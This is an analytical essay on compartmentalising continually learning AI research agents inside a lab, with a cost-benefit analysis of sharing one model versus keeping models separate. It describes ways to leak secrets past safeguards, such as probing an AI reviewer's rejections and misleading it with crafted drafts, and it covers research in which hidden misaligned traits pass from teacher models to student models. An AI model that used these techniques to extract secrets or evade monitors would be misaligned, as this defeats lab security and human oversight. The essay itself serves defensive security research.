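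Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testing versions one at a time can't keep up with systems that learn in use. Such a system can answer the same question differently a week later. Testing after every change would be ideal, but they consider it infeasible when changes are frequent and differ from user to user.

They are especially concerned about side effects. Learning can erode safety training, and changing one habit can alter another that seems unrelated. In one case they cite, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. Monitors may also miss faults that develop after release, because developers tune them on the version they released.

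Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system might change as well as its current state. Before release, testers would put copies through many sequences of experience, both ordinary and hostile, to find out which behaviours they can develop. After release, a monitor would try to predict from an instance's current state and incoming work whether it is likely to develop problems. They haven't built either, and they acknowledge that prediction may face the same obstacles as in other dynamical systems.

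The proposal applies to both arrangements and to memory shards, because new notes also change an agent's behaviour. Eight adapters develop separately, so testers have eight to examine, but each learns from a narrower range of work, and a lab can hold one back while the others continue. A shared model is a single system to test, but its development depends on the work in all eight compartments. To explore how it might change, testers would need realistic work from every compartment, and therefore clearance for all of them.

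Separate adapters need more testers. Compartments can share general tests of honesty or obedience to permissions, but only people cleared for ALPINE can judge whether its agents still give good advice on training recipes. At level 5, one person can't do this for more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Experts who can judge a subtle mistake in a training plan are much harder to find than spare GPUs to run the tests overnight.

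### Which costs grow

The next table repeats the earlier calculations for a lab that divides the same total work among 40 compartments instead of eight.

| Cost | Undivided | 8 compartments | 40 compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage with adapters | 140 GB | 149 GB | 184 GB |
| Storage with full copies | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 5,600 GB |
| Servers, if compartments can't share them | 97 | 128 | 187 |
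| Adapters for every compartment and every pair | – | 36 | 820 |
| Sessions for one round of behaviour tests | 3,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

For a frontier lab, storage is a minor cost, and so are training eight adapters and running them on shared servers. Ordinary serving software can easily handle eight adapters on one base, although Romijnders and colleagues say that keeping a separate model for each data source quickly becomes intractable. Separate hardware and repeated testing are the serious expenses, and both grow as compartments get narrower. The figure of 187 servers is slightly too low because each compartment needs a whole number of servers.

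The expense of separate hardware comes from security rules, not from the adapters themselves, so the lab can limit it by applying the strictest rules to only some compartments. If three of the eight compartments have their own servers and the other five share a pool, the lab needs about 111 servers under the same assumptions, 15% more than with full sharing.

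## Can general research skill be shared while specific secrets stay apart?

A lab with compartments would like SUMMIT's agents to become better researchers through ALPINE's work without learning ALPINE's recipes. This is a reasonable hope because much of what a good researcher knows isn't tied to any one recipe. Good researchers rerun a failed job with a different random seed before blaming the new idea, change one thing at a time, and distrust results that look too good. If the lab could share such habits across compartments, it would regain some of the benefit it loses by isolating them.

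Some lessons are easy to classify, but others only look general.

| Lesson | Could the lab share it? |
|---|---|
| Before believing a large gain, check whether test questions got into the training data. | Yes. It could appear in any textbook. |
| A sudden loss spike often comes from the data, not the learning rate. | Probably, if it names no data source or threshold. |
| Keep synthetic code below 30% of the mix. | Only if SUMMIT agrees, since this is a specific finding. |
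| When planning a large run, try one particular kind of learning-rate schedule first. | No. It sounds like judgement, but it reveals what worked. |

Suppose ALPINE spends months testing twelve kinds of schedule and finds that only one works at large scale. Its agents learn to propose that kind first, so they reach good results in fewer runs and seem to have better experimental judgement. But if a SUMMIT researcher asks an agent with this judgement to plan some experiments, the first item on the plan reveals ALPINE's result. Someone without that knowledge would need 6.5 attempts on average to find the right schedule. The schedules the agent never proposes also suggest what ALPINE tried without success.

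Outsiders can exploit this kind of leak. In *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), an attacker gave agents harmless diagnostic tasks, compared their behaviour with and without a hidden skill file, and worked out reusable instructions from the difference. Agents with the inferred instructions did 6.88 percentage points better on average than agents with no skill file. Cleaning the file's wording may not help much. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) tested skill files that make an agent imitate a particular person. The strongest cleaning reduced the personal information in the files by 14.1%, but the agents' accuracy on questions about the person fell by only 7.2%, and weaker cleaning slightly raised that accuracy.

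### A shared base trained on low-sensitivity work

The simplest partial arrangement avoids having to separate skills from secrets inside a single record:

1. The lab marks some projects as low-sensitivity before they begin, such as reproducing published papers or fixing internal tools.
2. Agents do this work on the base model alone, without any compartment's adapter or notes.
3. The lab trains the base model on the records and gives the result to every compartment.
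4. Each sensitive compartment trains its own adapter on top and sends nothing back.

The second step is easy to overlook. If an ALPINE agent fixes a shared tool with ALPINE's adapter switched on, its choices may reflect ALPINE's secrets. The record of that work would then carry those secrets into the common base, even though the task itself was not sensitive.

This arrangement keeps the protection of separate adapters, and nobody has to search session logs for secrets. But reproducing old papers may not teach the judgement the lab wants most, such as when to stop a run that has already cost millions of dollars. The lab could set harder practice problems on public data, though it can't practise cheaply at the largest scale.

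### Reviewed summaries in a common memory

Sensitive work can also contribute to general research skill through reviewed summaries. For example, when an ALPINE agent finishes a project, it drafts a short lesson. A reviewer cleared for ALPINE removes whatever would reveal the recipe, much as in RAND's transfer to Dr. Chen. The lab then adds the edited lesson to a memory that all agents can search, while the session record stays in ALPINE.

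*Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), a survey of agents that learn together without pooling their raw data, describes a system of this type. Each participant uploads summaries of its reasoning but not the original problems, and a server distils them into a library of insights. The server can't average summaries as it could model weights, so a language model has to merge them, and that model is another agent with access to everyone's submissions.

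*FederatedSkill* (2026) measured how much sensitive detail from session records leaked into the shared text. An AI model listed the sensitive items in each record, such as file paths and people's names. An item counted as leaked if it appeared in the shared text or if two AI judges from different providers agreed that the text revealed it.

| Text | Sensitive items it revealed (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw session record | 100 |
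| Crude summary | 52.0 |
| Public description of the task | 22.5 |
| Update to a skill file, as sent to the others | 5.1 |
| Shared library after the last round | 3.1 |

The skill updates revealed less than the public task descriptions did, which is encouraging. But the measurement excluded words that the skill needed to work. That exclusion is sensible when the secret is a file path or a customer's name, but in a training recipe those words may be the secret. Removing names also doesn't fully hide where a lesson came from. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an observer could still guess the source of sanitised skills more often than chance.

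A common memory doesn't have to be open to everyone. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, gives each note an audience, the set of people who may see it. If an agent derives a note $m$ from a set of sources $S$, its audience is

$$\text{Aud}(m) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \text{Aud}(s),$$

so only people entitled to every source may read it. This is the labelling rule from the reader's side. Only an explicit decision about one particular note can widen its audience, and the software discards forbidden notes before it ranks the rest.

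In tests on 10,000 simulated conversation histories, no forbidden note entered any of 200,000 contexts when the search filtered by permission. A search that ignored permissions put forbidden notes into 82% of its contexts. It also found fewer of the notes that people were entitled to see, partly because forbidden ones took up places in the results. The filter's design guarantees that no forbidden note gets through if the labels and identities are right, so the experiment is mainly evidence that filtering doesn't make search worse.

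Under one of Liu's rules, if someone can read a source only through a special grant, the system won't store anything derived from it. This would be awkward in a lab, because a SUMMIT agent could read ALPINE's released summary but couldn't save what it learned from using the summary. It would be better for the reviewer to publish the summary as a new note with its own, wider audience.

### Reading common lessons without writing any back

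One-way flow lets sensitive compartments learn from the common memory but not contribute to it. The idea comes from the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s for American military computers. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) adapts it to AI agents. A label has a level $\ell$, such as low or high, and a set of categories $C$, such as $\{\text{ALPINE}\}$. One label dominates another if

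$$\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \quad\text{and}\quad C_1 \supseteq C_2.$$

An agent may read something only if the agent's label dominates that thing's label ("no read up"), and may write to something only if that thing's label dominates the agent's ("no write down"). The common memory has a low level and no categories, so ALPINE's agents can read it but can't write to it. ALPINE and SUMMIT can't read each other's notes because neither project's set of categories contains the other's.

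A search query can break the second rule without anyone noticing. If an ALPINE agent searches the common memory for "instability with 40% synthetic code", the server's log now holds a hint about ALPINE's work. Each sensitive compartment should therefore search its own local copy of the memory.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive because a session takes on the labels of everything the agent reads. Starting a fresh session for ordinary work avoids this.

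Bell–LaPadula protects the secrecy of information but not its trustworthiness. *SPA* (2026) explains that a companion model called Biba keeps low-trust information from influencing actions that need more trustworthy inputs. A memory that all eight compartments read needs some such protection, because a false or malicious note in it could mislead them all.

We can use the earlier illustration to estimate how much one-way flow would reduce capability. Each outside lesson is worth a tenth of a compartment's own ($t = 0.1$), and we assume that three of the eight compartments only read.

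| Arrangement | Effective experience | Reducible error compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | $1.7n$ | – |
| One-way flow, sensitive compartments | $1.5n$ | 4% higher |
| One-way flow, the other five | $1.4n$ | 6% higher |
| Full isolation | $n$ | 17% higher |

Under these assumptions, the lab recovers most of the loss, and the ordinary compartments lose slightly more than the sensitive ones. But the calculation treats all outside lessons as equally useful. If the most useful lessons for ALPINE come from SUMMIT and both compartments are sensitive, neither gets the lessons it needs most.

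### Waiting until a secret loses its value

In delayed consolidation, each compartment at first trains its own adapter and keeps its own session records. At set intervals, the compartment's owners check whether a rival has published each secret or the lab has replaced it. When every secret in a batch of records has lost its value, the owners remove the batch's label and the lab trains the common model on it.

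Algorithmic insights can age quickly. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a recipe that halves the computing power needed is worth about eight months of the field's average progress. But if the saving can be combined with later improvements, the recipe stays valuable until someone else finds it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter boundaries for techniques that stay valuable for an unusually long time. Techniques specific to dangerous capabilities may never become safe to share.

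Waiting makes review easier because people can go through old batches without holding up current work. But old logs can still reveal current secrets. For example, a record of why ALPINE abandoned one method may show which method it uses now. The lessons also arrive late, perhaps after the lab has replaced the model they were about.

### DOMBA: keeping what two models both know

A lab can compare two models to identify general knowledge, instead of asking a reviewer to decide. If models with different secrets have learned the same habit, it probably doesn't depend on either secret. *DOMBA* (AAAI 2025) applies this idea to every token a model generates.

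It works as follows:

1. The lab divides its access levels, which correspond to compartments, into two halves and trains one model on each. Suppose ALPINE is in the first half and SUMMIT in the second.
2. For SUMMIT's users, it trains the first model further on SUMMIT's data, so that both models know what SUMMIT may know.
3. When a SUMMIT user asks something, both models score every possible next token, and the system favours tokens that both consider likely.

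Let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives token $t$, and let $g_i$ be the geometric mean of its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DOMBA first computes how far each token stands out, $r_i(t) = p_i(t)/g_i$, and then combines the two models as

$$p(t) = \frac{f(r_1(t), r_2(t))}{\sum_u f(r_1(u), r_2(u))}.$$

The function $f$ is a kind of average that can't exceed $\lambda$ times the smaller value, where $\lambda$ is 1 for the minimum and 2 for the harmonic mean. Suppose a possible next word would name ALPINE's schedule. The first model gives it $r_1 = 1{,}000$, and the second, which has never seen ALPINE's data, gives it $r_2 = 3$. The minimum is 3, while an ordinary average is about 500, which would let the secret through.

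The exposure bound limits how much more a token can stand out in the combined model than in the less confident one:

$$\frac{r(t)}{\min(r_1(t), r_2(t))} \le \lambda\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $r(t)$ is the combined model's value, and $D$ is the geometric mean, over all tokens, of the ratio of the larger of $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the smaller. If the two models agree about most tokens, $D$ is close to 1 and the bound is tight. Taking the minimum guarantees a limit of $\sqrt{D}$, and no other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower one.

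The experiments used a 117-million-parameter model from 2018 and two public datasets. One dataset had reviews of 50 films and the other had recipes for 10 kinds of dish, with each film or kind of dish treated as a separate access level. The secrets were cast members' names in the reviews and distinctive ingredients in the recipes. An attacker tried to tell real secrets from false ones of the same type. Perplexity is measured on new text that the user is allowed to see, and lower is better.

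| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack AUC, recipes | Attack AUC, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| Two halves with an ordinary average | 17.8 | 43.6 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DOMBA, using the minimum | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA closed about nine-tenths of the gap in perplexity between separate models and the unprotected model. The attack still did slightly better than guessing, whereas separate models needed no such test. Another test used a phrase of seven random words, planted 30 times in each level's data. For the recipes, the unprotected model gave a higher probability than the planted phrase to only about one in 23,000 phrases of the same length. With DOMBA, about one in seven had a higher probability, so the planted phrase barely stood out. No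 token's exposure exceeded 4.69 in any run, compared with up to 13 billion for the ordinary average.

Separate models would probably compare better with a shared model in a lab, which would start from a frontier base model that already writes well. Here, each separate model started from a weak model that still had much to learn about ordinary writing, and it trained on a few hundred to about two thousand documents.

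The bound also applies to each token separately, so the guarantee is weaker for a long answer than for a single word. If each token can be twice as exposed, a ten-token phrase can be about 1,000 times as exposed.

**The method fails when a secret is in both halves.** Both models then give it a high score, so the minimum of the two scores is also high. DOMBA therefore requires compartments that share a secret to go into the same half. It expects most organisations to meet this condition because their documents cover diverse topics. An AI lab might not meet it, because ALPINE shares results with SUMMIT, SUMMIT's data mixes appear in the research prototypes, and the deployment team knows something about all of them. If a chain of shared secrets links all eight compartments, no valid split exists. Two compartments in different halves can also discover the same trick independently, and the system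 would then make it available to the other six.

DOMBA suppresses the schedule preference, as the lab wants, as long as only one half has learned it. This protection applies to every token, so it covers code and plans as well as answers. But it also suppresses a useful debugging habit that only one half has learned. The lab must run both models for every session and guard both sets of weights, because each contains several compartments' secrets. To save on running costs, the DOMBA paper suggests training a single student model to imitate the pair.

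### Training a common model on a compartment model's outputs

A lab could also train the common model directly to imitate ALPINE's model, a technique called distillation. ALPINE's model would solve thousands of public problems, a reviewer would check the answers for secrets, and the common model would train on the answers that pass. The common model would never see ALPINE's records, so it might learn how ALPINE's model approaches a problem without learning ALPINE's secrets.

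Distillation removes most word-for-word memorisation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found 1,955 passages that a teacher could recite but a normally trained model of the student's size couldn't. The student could recite only 18 of them. But it had trained on the same text as its teacher, so the experiment didn't test withholding data from a student. This student also learned by copying the teacher's probabilities for each token. A student trained on text the teacher wrote, which a lab could review more easily, inherited 2.7 times as many of the passages that the teacher had memorised and the normally trained model hadn't.

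*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to the lab's situation. The teacher trained on 5,500 private examples, and the students learned from it using 5,500 different ones. Attackers who questioned only the students could identify the teacher's training examples better than chance, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83 depending on the method. Students could also reproduce 11.35% of the private examples that the teacher had memorised. The models were old, and the largest had 7 billion parameters, but the result undermines the assumption that a student trained on public questions can't reveal private data.

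*Leaky Students* (2026) reports that adding differential privacy to the student's adapter made a similar attack little better than guessing, but also reduced the gains from distillation. Differential privacy protects individual records, but not a trick that appears in many of them.

Harmless-looking text can also carry a teacher model's habits to a student. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, first released in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only numbers and punctuation, then trained a student on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on its correct,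 filtered solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta\theta_T$ from some starting weights, and a student with the same starting weights takes a small step $\Delta\theta_S$ to imitate it on any data at all. Then

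$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves away from what the teacher learned and almost always moves towards it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a less formal explanation: both models contain the same meaningless connections, for example between owls and certain numbers, so a pattern that tells a person nothing can still affect the student.

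Eight adapters on one base model meet this condition. A reviewer could read every line that ALPINE's model wrote, find nothing wrong, and still let some of that model's habits through. Notes seem safer in this respect, because a model that read the same numbers in its context without training on them didn't pick up the preference.

A liking for owls and a tendency to misbehave are traits, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about recipes. A recipe may have dozens of exact settings, while a preference contains very little information. But the hard example at the start of this section was also a preference, for one kind of schedule over eleven others. It looks more like the preference for owls than a full recipe does, though nobody seems to have tested whether such a preference passes between research agents.

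Later work shows that a teacher model can pass on more than traits to a student. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no student could know from public text. The student then trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, with all digits and task-related words removed. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned the task only when it copied the teacher's token probabilities, and explained none of the variation when it trained on the written text alone.

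Training on written text alone improved a skill the student already had. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different model family gained essentially nothing. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't know why transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others.

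The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student trained with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was tested with its training system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original 8.9%. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. However, Cloud and colleagues found it in a small image classifier, so adapters may not be the whole explanation.

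As a precaution, a lab that distils anyway can use written text instead of token probabilities, fine-tune the whole student, or give the common model a different base from ALPINE's. The last option is the best supported against hidden transfer, but it requires maintaining two base models. Engineers could also inspect the student's update before releasing it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from a student's LoRA weights by comparing them with directions that stand for words in the base model. This method suits a trait like "owl" better than a recipe that no single word describes. Until better tests exist, a student of ALPINE's model should keep ALPINE's label.

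### Who reviews the summaries?

Sharing lessons through reviewed summaries requires enough reviewers to read them all. Suppose the lab runs 800 research agents, each agent drafts ten summaries a day, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing the 8,000 summaries would take about 1,330 hours a day, or 167 full-time reviewers. If two people must approve each summary, as at RAND's level 4, the lab needs 333. All of them would have to understand frontier research, and the lab would probably prefer to have such people doing research instead.

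Ten minutes may not be enough. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a study of 17,022 published skill files, which found that 520 leaked passwords or other credentials. In 76.3% of cases, an inspector had to read the text and the code together to see the leak. A reviewer who finds a password will recognise it, but might mistake a research secret such as "try this schedule first" for ordinary good advice and approve it.

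The lab can reduce the review work by restricting what agents may submit. A form could ask for the symptom, the likely cause and the check that confirmed it, and forbid settings, thresholds and rankings of methods. It would let through most debugging habits and block the schedule preference, but it would also block some of the best advice. Duplicates wouldn't need a second review.

An AI reviewer cleared for all eight compartments could read 8,000 drafts a day and check each against everything the lab wants to protect, but it would also put every secret in a single system. Anyone who stole its notes or weights, or got it to reveal them, could obtain secrets from all eight compartments. If the reviewer learned from its decisions, it would in effect become the shared model.

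The reviewer's decisions leak information too. A SUMMIT agent could submit twelve lessons, each recommending a different schedule, and see which one the reviewer blocked. Drafts can also contain text designed to mislead the reviewer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proves that its system blocks every forbidden transfer of private data unless the checker wrongly answers "safe".

A separate AI reviewer for each compartment would be much safer. ALPINE's reviewer would have access to ALPINE's secrets and to the common memory, which is open to everyone. It would judge only ALPINE's drafts, report rejections only inside ALPINE, and keep its weights fixed. It could detect that a draft would reveal a secret when combined with a summary already in the common memory. But neither it nor, at level 5, any human reviewer could detect that the same draft would reveal a secret to someone who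 knows SUMMIT's unpublished results.

People would still need to check a sample. If 1% of the day's 8,000 approved summaries leaked something and people reread 5% of the summaries, they would catch about four of the 80 leaks, assuming they recognised every leak they read. That's enough to discover that the AI reviewer has a problem, but the other 76 or so leaks would already be in the common memory. Holding new summaries back for a week would give people time to find a pattern and withdraw similar summaries before any agent reads them.

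## Will competition push labs towards one shared model?

Reviewed summaries, one-way flow and delayed consolidation let some lessons pass between compartments, but each slows a lab down or ties up people who could be doing research. A lab racing its rivals may skip them and train one model on everything. The best-known argument for pooling experience this way comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who first made it about the whole economy.

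### The case for pooling experience

In January 2025, Dwarkesh Patel published an essay about companies staffed entirely by AI. He complained in its opening, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes, that people were thinking too much about how clever each model would be. He said they were overlooking the advantages AI workers would have as a group because they are digital, which lets engineers copy, distil and merge them.

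Patel applied this to continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Models at the time didn't get better at a job with practice, as a new employee does. Patel argued that once they could, copies doing different jobs could "amalgamate their learnings", so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Such a system, Patel thought, might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further improvements to the algorithms. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do.

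OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with part of this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He described a superintelligence as an eager student who learns to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that already knows every job. Patel then suggested merging what all the copies learn. Sutskever answered that rapid economic growth was likely, but its speed was hard to predict because much of the world moves slowly.

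In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel argues that if models learn from use, the lab with the best model will attract the hardest work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. Holding a model back would then put a lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, which under continual learning would have meant four months without learning from customers. Patel concedes that combining many separately updated versions may be harder than updating one, but expects labs to manage it.

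The same reasoning applies inside a lab. If SUMMIT's lessons make ALPINE's agents better researchers, a lab that pools its lessons builds better models sooner, and its rivals have to do the same or fall behind. This depends on whether the lessons carry over, and in the experiments described earlier, the gains ranged from large to none.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason to pool what models learn in a comment on the June 2025 essay. He expected AI systems to learn less efficiently than people for some time, and to compensate partly by learning something once, at great expense, and sharing the result with every copy. A lab with eight sealed compartments would pay to learn some of the same things eight times.

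Patel has also pointed out that the gains from learning diminish. In a December 2025 passage quoted by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would learn less. A compartment with thousands of agents may likewise have learned most of what it can from its own work. But other compartments do different work, so lessons from them could still be new.

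### How "AI 2027" treats continual learning

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain starts updating the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Its successor, Agent-3, also has long-term memory banks, and all of a company's agents share some of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, wrote in a comment on Patel's June essay that the early stages are ordinary fine-tuning runs, repeated weekly and then daily, with more and more data from real work.

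OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to the immediate team, company leaders and a few dozen officials. This restriction applies to the project as a whole, so it doesn't divide what the model learns. In February, Chinese spies use an insider's administrator credentials to steal the weights. They copy about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers and finish in less than two hours.

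The scenario is fiction, so it shows only what some well-informed forecasters found plausible. But it illustrates how the two parts of the problem are connected, because the daily updates that make Agent-2 valuable to OpenBrain are also in the file that the spies steal.

### Does fast progress need a shared model?

Patel became much more confident about AI research in November 2026, predicting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Part of the evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research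 and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic has publicly described agents that keep notes and run on fixed weights. If its internal research agents also work this way, a lab can speed up a great deal without merging its separate adapters or model copies. However, Patel attributes much of AI's recent success in mathematics to persistence and to a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and expects both to matter even more in AI research. Compartments restrict the ability to connect ideas. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack.

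Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Patel's original worry was mistaken. His *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is already on. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes his view that labs need only keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Others have described how this might happen. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

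If Lambert is right, labs still have a reason to share lessons, but they can share them as text, which is easier to restrict and withdraw than weights. His argument therefore weakens the case that competition will push labs towards one shared set of weights much more than the case that it will push them to share lessons.

If he is wrong and important lessons require changing all of a model's weights, serving costs add to the pressure to consolidate. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 texts at once. Someone running a private version for one session at a time might need over 100 times as much computing per word, so a small compartment would have a strong reason to join the shared model.

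### A break-even example

Whether a lab benefits from consolidating depends on how much faster it would progress and how much more a thief could take. In an invented example, a lab leads its rivals by six months, and sharing everything internally would add 1.2 months to that lead each year. If the lab consolidates, it loses the whole six months in one theft. If it keeps eight equally valuable compartments apart, a thief gets only one and the lab loses 0.75 months.

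Let $g$ be the yearly gain from sharing, $L$ the loss from a theft under consolidation, $s$ the loss under separation, and $p$ the yearly chance of a theft. Consolidation pays on average when $g - pL > -ps$, or

$$p < \frac{g}{L - s} = \frac{1.2}{6 - 0.75} \approx 0.23.$$

The lab should consolidate if it thinks the yearly chance of theft is below about 23%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

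| Assumption | Calculation | Consolidation pays if the yearly chance of theft is below |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 ÷ (6 − 0.75) | 23% |
| Sharing adds 3.6 months a year | 3.6 ÷ (6 − 0.75) | 69% |
| The lab leads by 12 months | 1.2 ÷ (12 − 1.5) | 11% |
| The lab leads by 2 months | 1.2 ÷ (2 − 0.25) | 69% |
| A thief who gets in reaches four compartments | 1.2 ÷ (6 − 3) | 40% |
| A thief who gets in reaches all eight | The loss is 6 months either way | 100% |

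In the last case, separation protects nothing from an intruder. This could happen if one administrator account controls the servers for all eight compartments. The lab would still give up 1.2 months a year, so badly enforced compartments would leave it worse off than having none.

A lab with a small lead has less to lose from theft, so it has more reason to consolidate into one shared model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lab that thinks mainly about its American competitors would therefore tolerate much more risk of theft than one that thinks mainly about China.

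The example also assumes that thieves are no more likely to succeed when there are eight targets. If they attack each compartment separately, with the same chance $p$ of success at each, the average yearly loss under separation is $8 \times 0.75p = 6p$, the same as under consolidation. The lab would suffer small thefts more often but almost never lose everything at once. However, some secrets are worth more together, which favours separation. A thief who has ALPINE's recipe but not SUMMIT's data mix may gain less than an eighth of the total.

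### How much is a stolen secret worth?

The lab in the example loses six months to the theft because we assumed that its whole lead comes from what its systems have learned. People who follow the labs closely disagree about how much of a lab's lead comes from secrets.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He also estimated that efficiency improves by roughly half an order of magnitude each year, which makes a tenfold advantage worth about two years of progress. If a consolidated lab lost 24 months to a theft, the threshold would fall to about 6%.

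Buck and Anders reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* They guess that an employee's access to one lab's private information is worth about as much as seeing everything semi-public 2.5 months early. They consider algorithms and architecture the least important part of that information, and point out that openly released models aren't far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. If a theft set a lab back 2.5 months, consolidation would be worthwhile at any yearly risk of theft below 55%.

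Buck and Anders's estimate of 2.5 months, however, measures what would help a well-connected safety researcher, who has little use for a better training recipe. They also acknowledge that developers of open models probably trained them partly on closed models' outputs, so open models can perform almost as well as closed ones even when their developers' methods are further behind. One reader replied that labs seemed to have kept many trade secrets, and couldn't reconcile this with how well open models perform.

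Events since 2024 fit the lower estimate better. Aschenbrenner expected labs to diverge widely once they stopped publishing, with a few American labs far ahead unless their secrets leaked. By Amodei's account, the labs are still only months apart. Either the secrets matter less than Aschenbrenner thought, or they leak as quickly as he feared. Both explanations weaken the case for separate models. Buck and Anders say that some ideas already travel between companies through gossip. If so, separating the models would block only one of several ways that ideas leak.

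If a lab's secrets are worth little to rivals, that weakens the case for separation more than the case for sharing. A rival that has already discovered ALPINE's trick gains nothing by stealing it, but SUMMIT's agents could still benefit from learning it. Theft could also become more valuable as models learn more. A thief can learn what worked from a stolen document, but a stolen model trained on years of research may be able to continue that research.

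### Why a lab's best choice may be bad for everyone else

A lab can notice faster work more easily than theft. If agents finish projects 10% sooner after the lab pools their records, managers will know within a month or two. But a stolen copy leaves the original in place, so the lab may never learn that anyone took it. Suppose the true chance of theft is 40% a year but the lab detects only one theft in four. If it relies on its own records, it will estimate the risk at about 10%, well below the 23% threshold, and consolidate when it shouldn't.

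Even a lab that detected every theft would need time to learn how high the risk is. If the chance of theft is 30% a year, about one lab in three would go three years without one, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. Managers at such a lab could easily conclude that the compartments had been a waste of effort.

The lab also bears only part of the loss. Other people suffer if a thief uses a stolen model for cyberattacks, or if a smaller lead leaves less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years gives a country room to be careful that a lead of one or two months doesn't. If each theft harms the rest of society as much as it harms the lab, society's threshold is half the lab's, about 11%. When the risk is between 11% and 23%, consolidation helps the lab but harms society as a whole. Faster research also has public benefits that the lab doesn't capture, such as new medicines,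 and counting those would raise society's threshold.

Competition makes the problem worse because part of each lab's gain is only an advantage over the other labs. The table shows the average result, in months per year, for one of two labs that care mainly about beating each other. Each lab has the same losses from theft as before and a 15% chance of being robbed each year.

| | Rival keeps compartments | Rival consolidates |
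|---|---|---|
| This lab keeps compartments | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| This lab consolidates | +0.3 | −0.9 |

The lab does better by consolidating, whatever its rival does. But if both consolidate, each ends up with a payoff of −0.9 instead of −0.1, because the gains in speed cancel out while the larger losses from theft remain. Aschenbrenner calls security a tragedy of the commons for this reason. His example is a security measure that slows a lab by 10%, or 1.2 months a year.

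The disadvantages of keeping compartments don't fully cancel out if there is a third competitor. If both American labs keep compartments while a Chinese lab pools everything, both lose ground to it.

### Pressure to keep models apart

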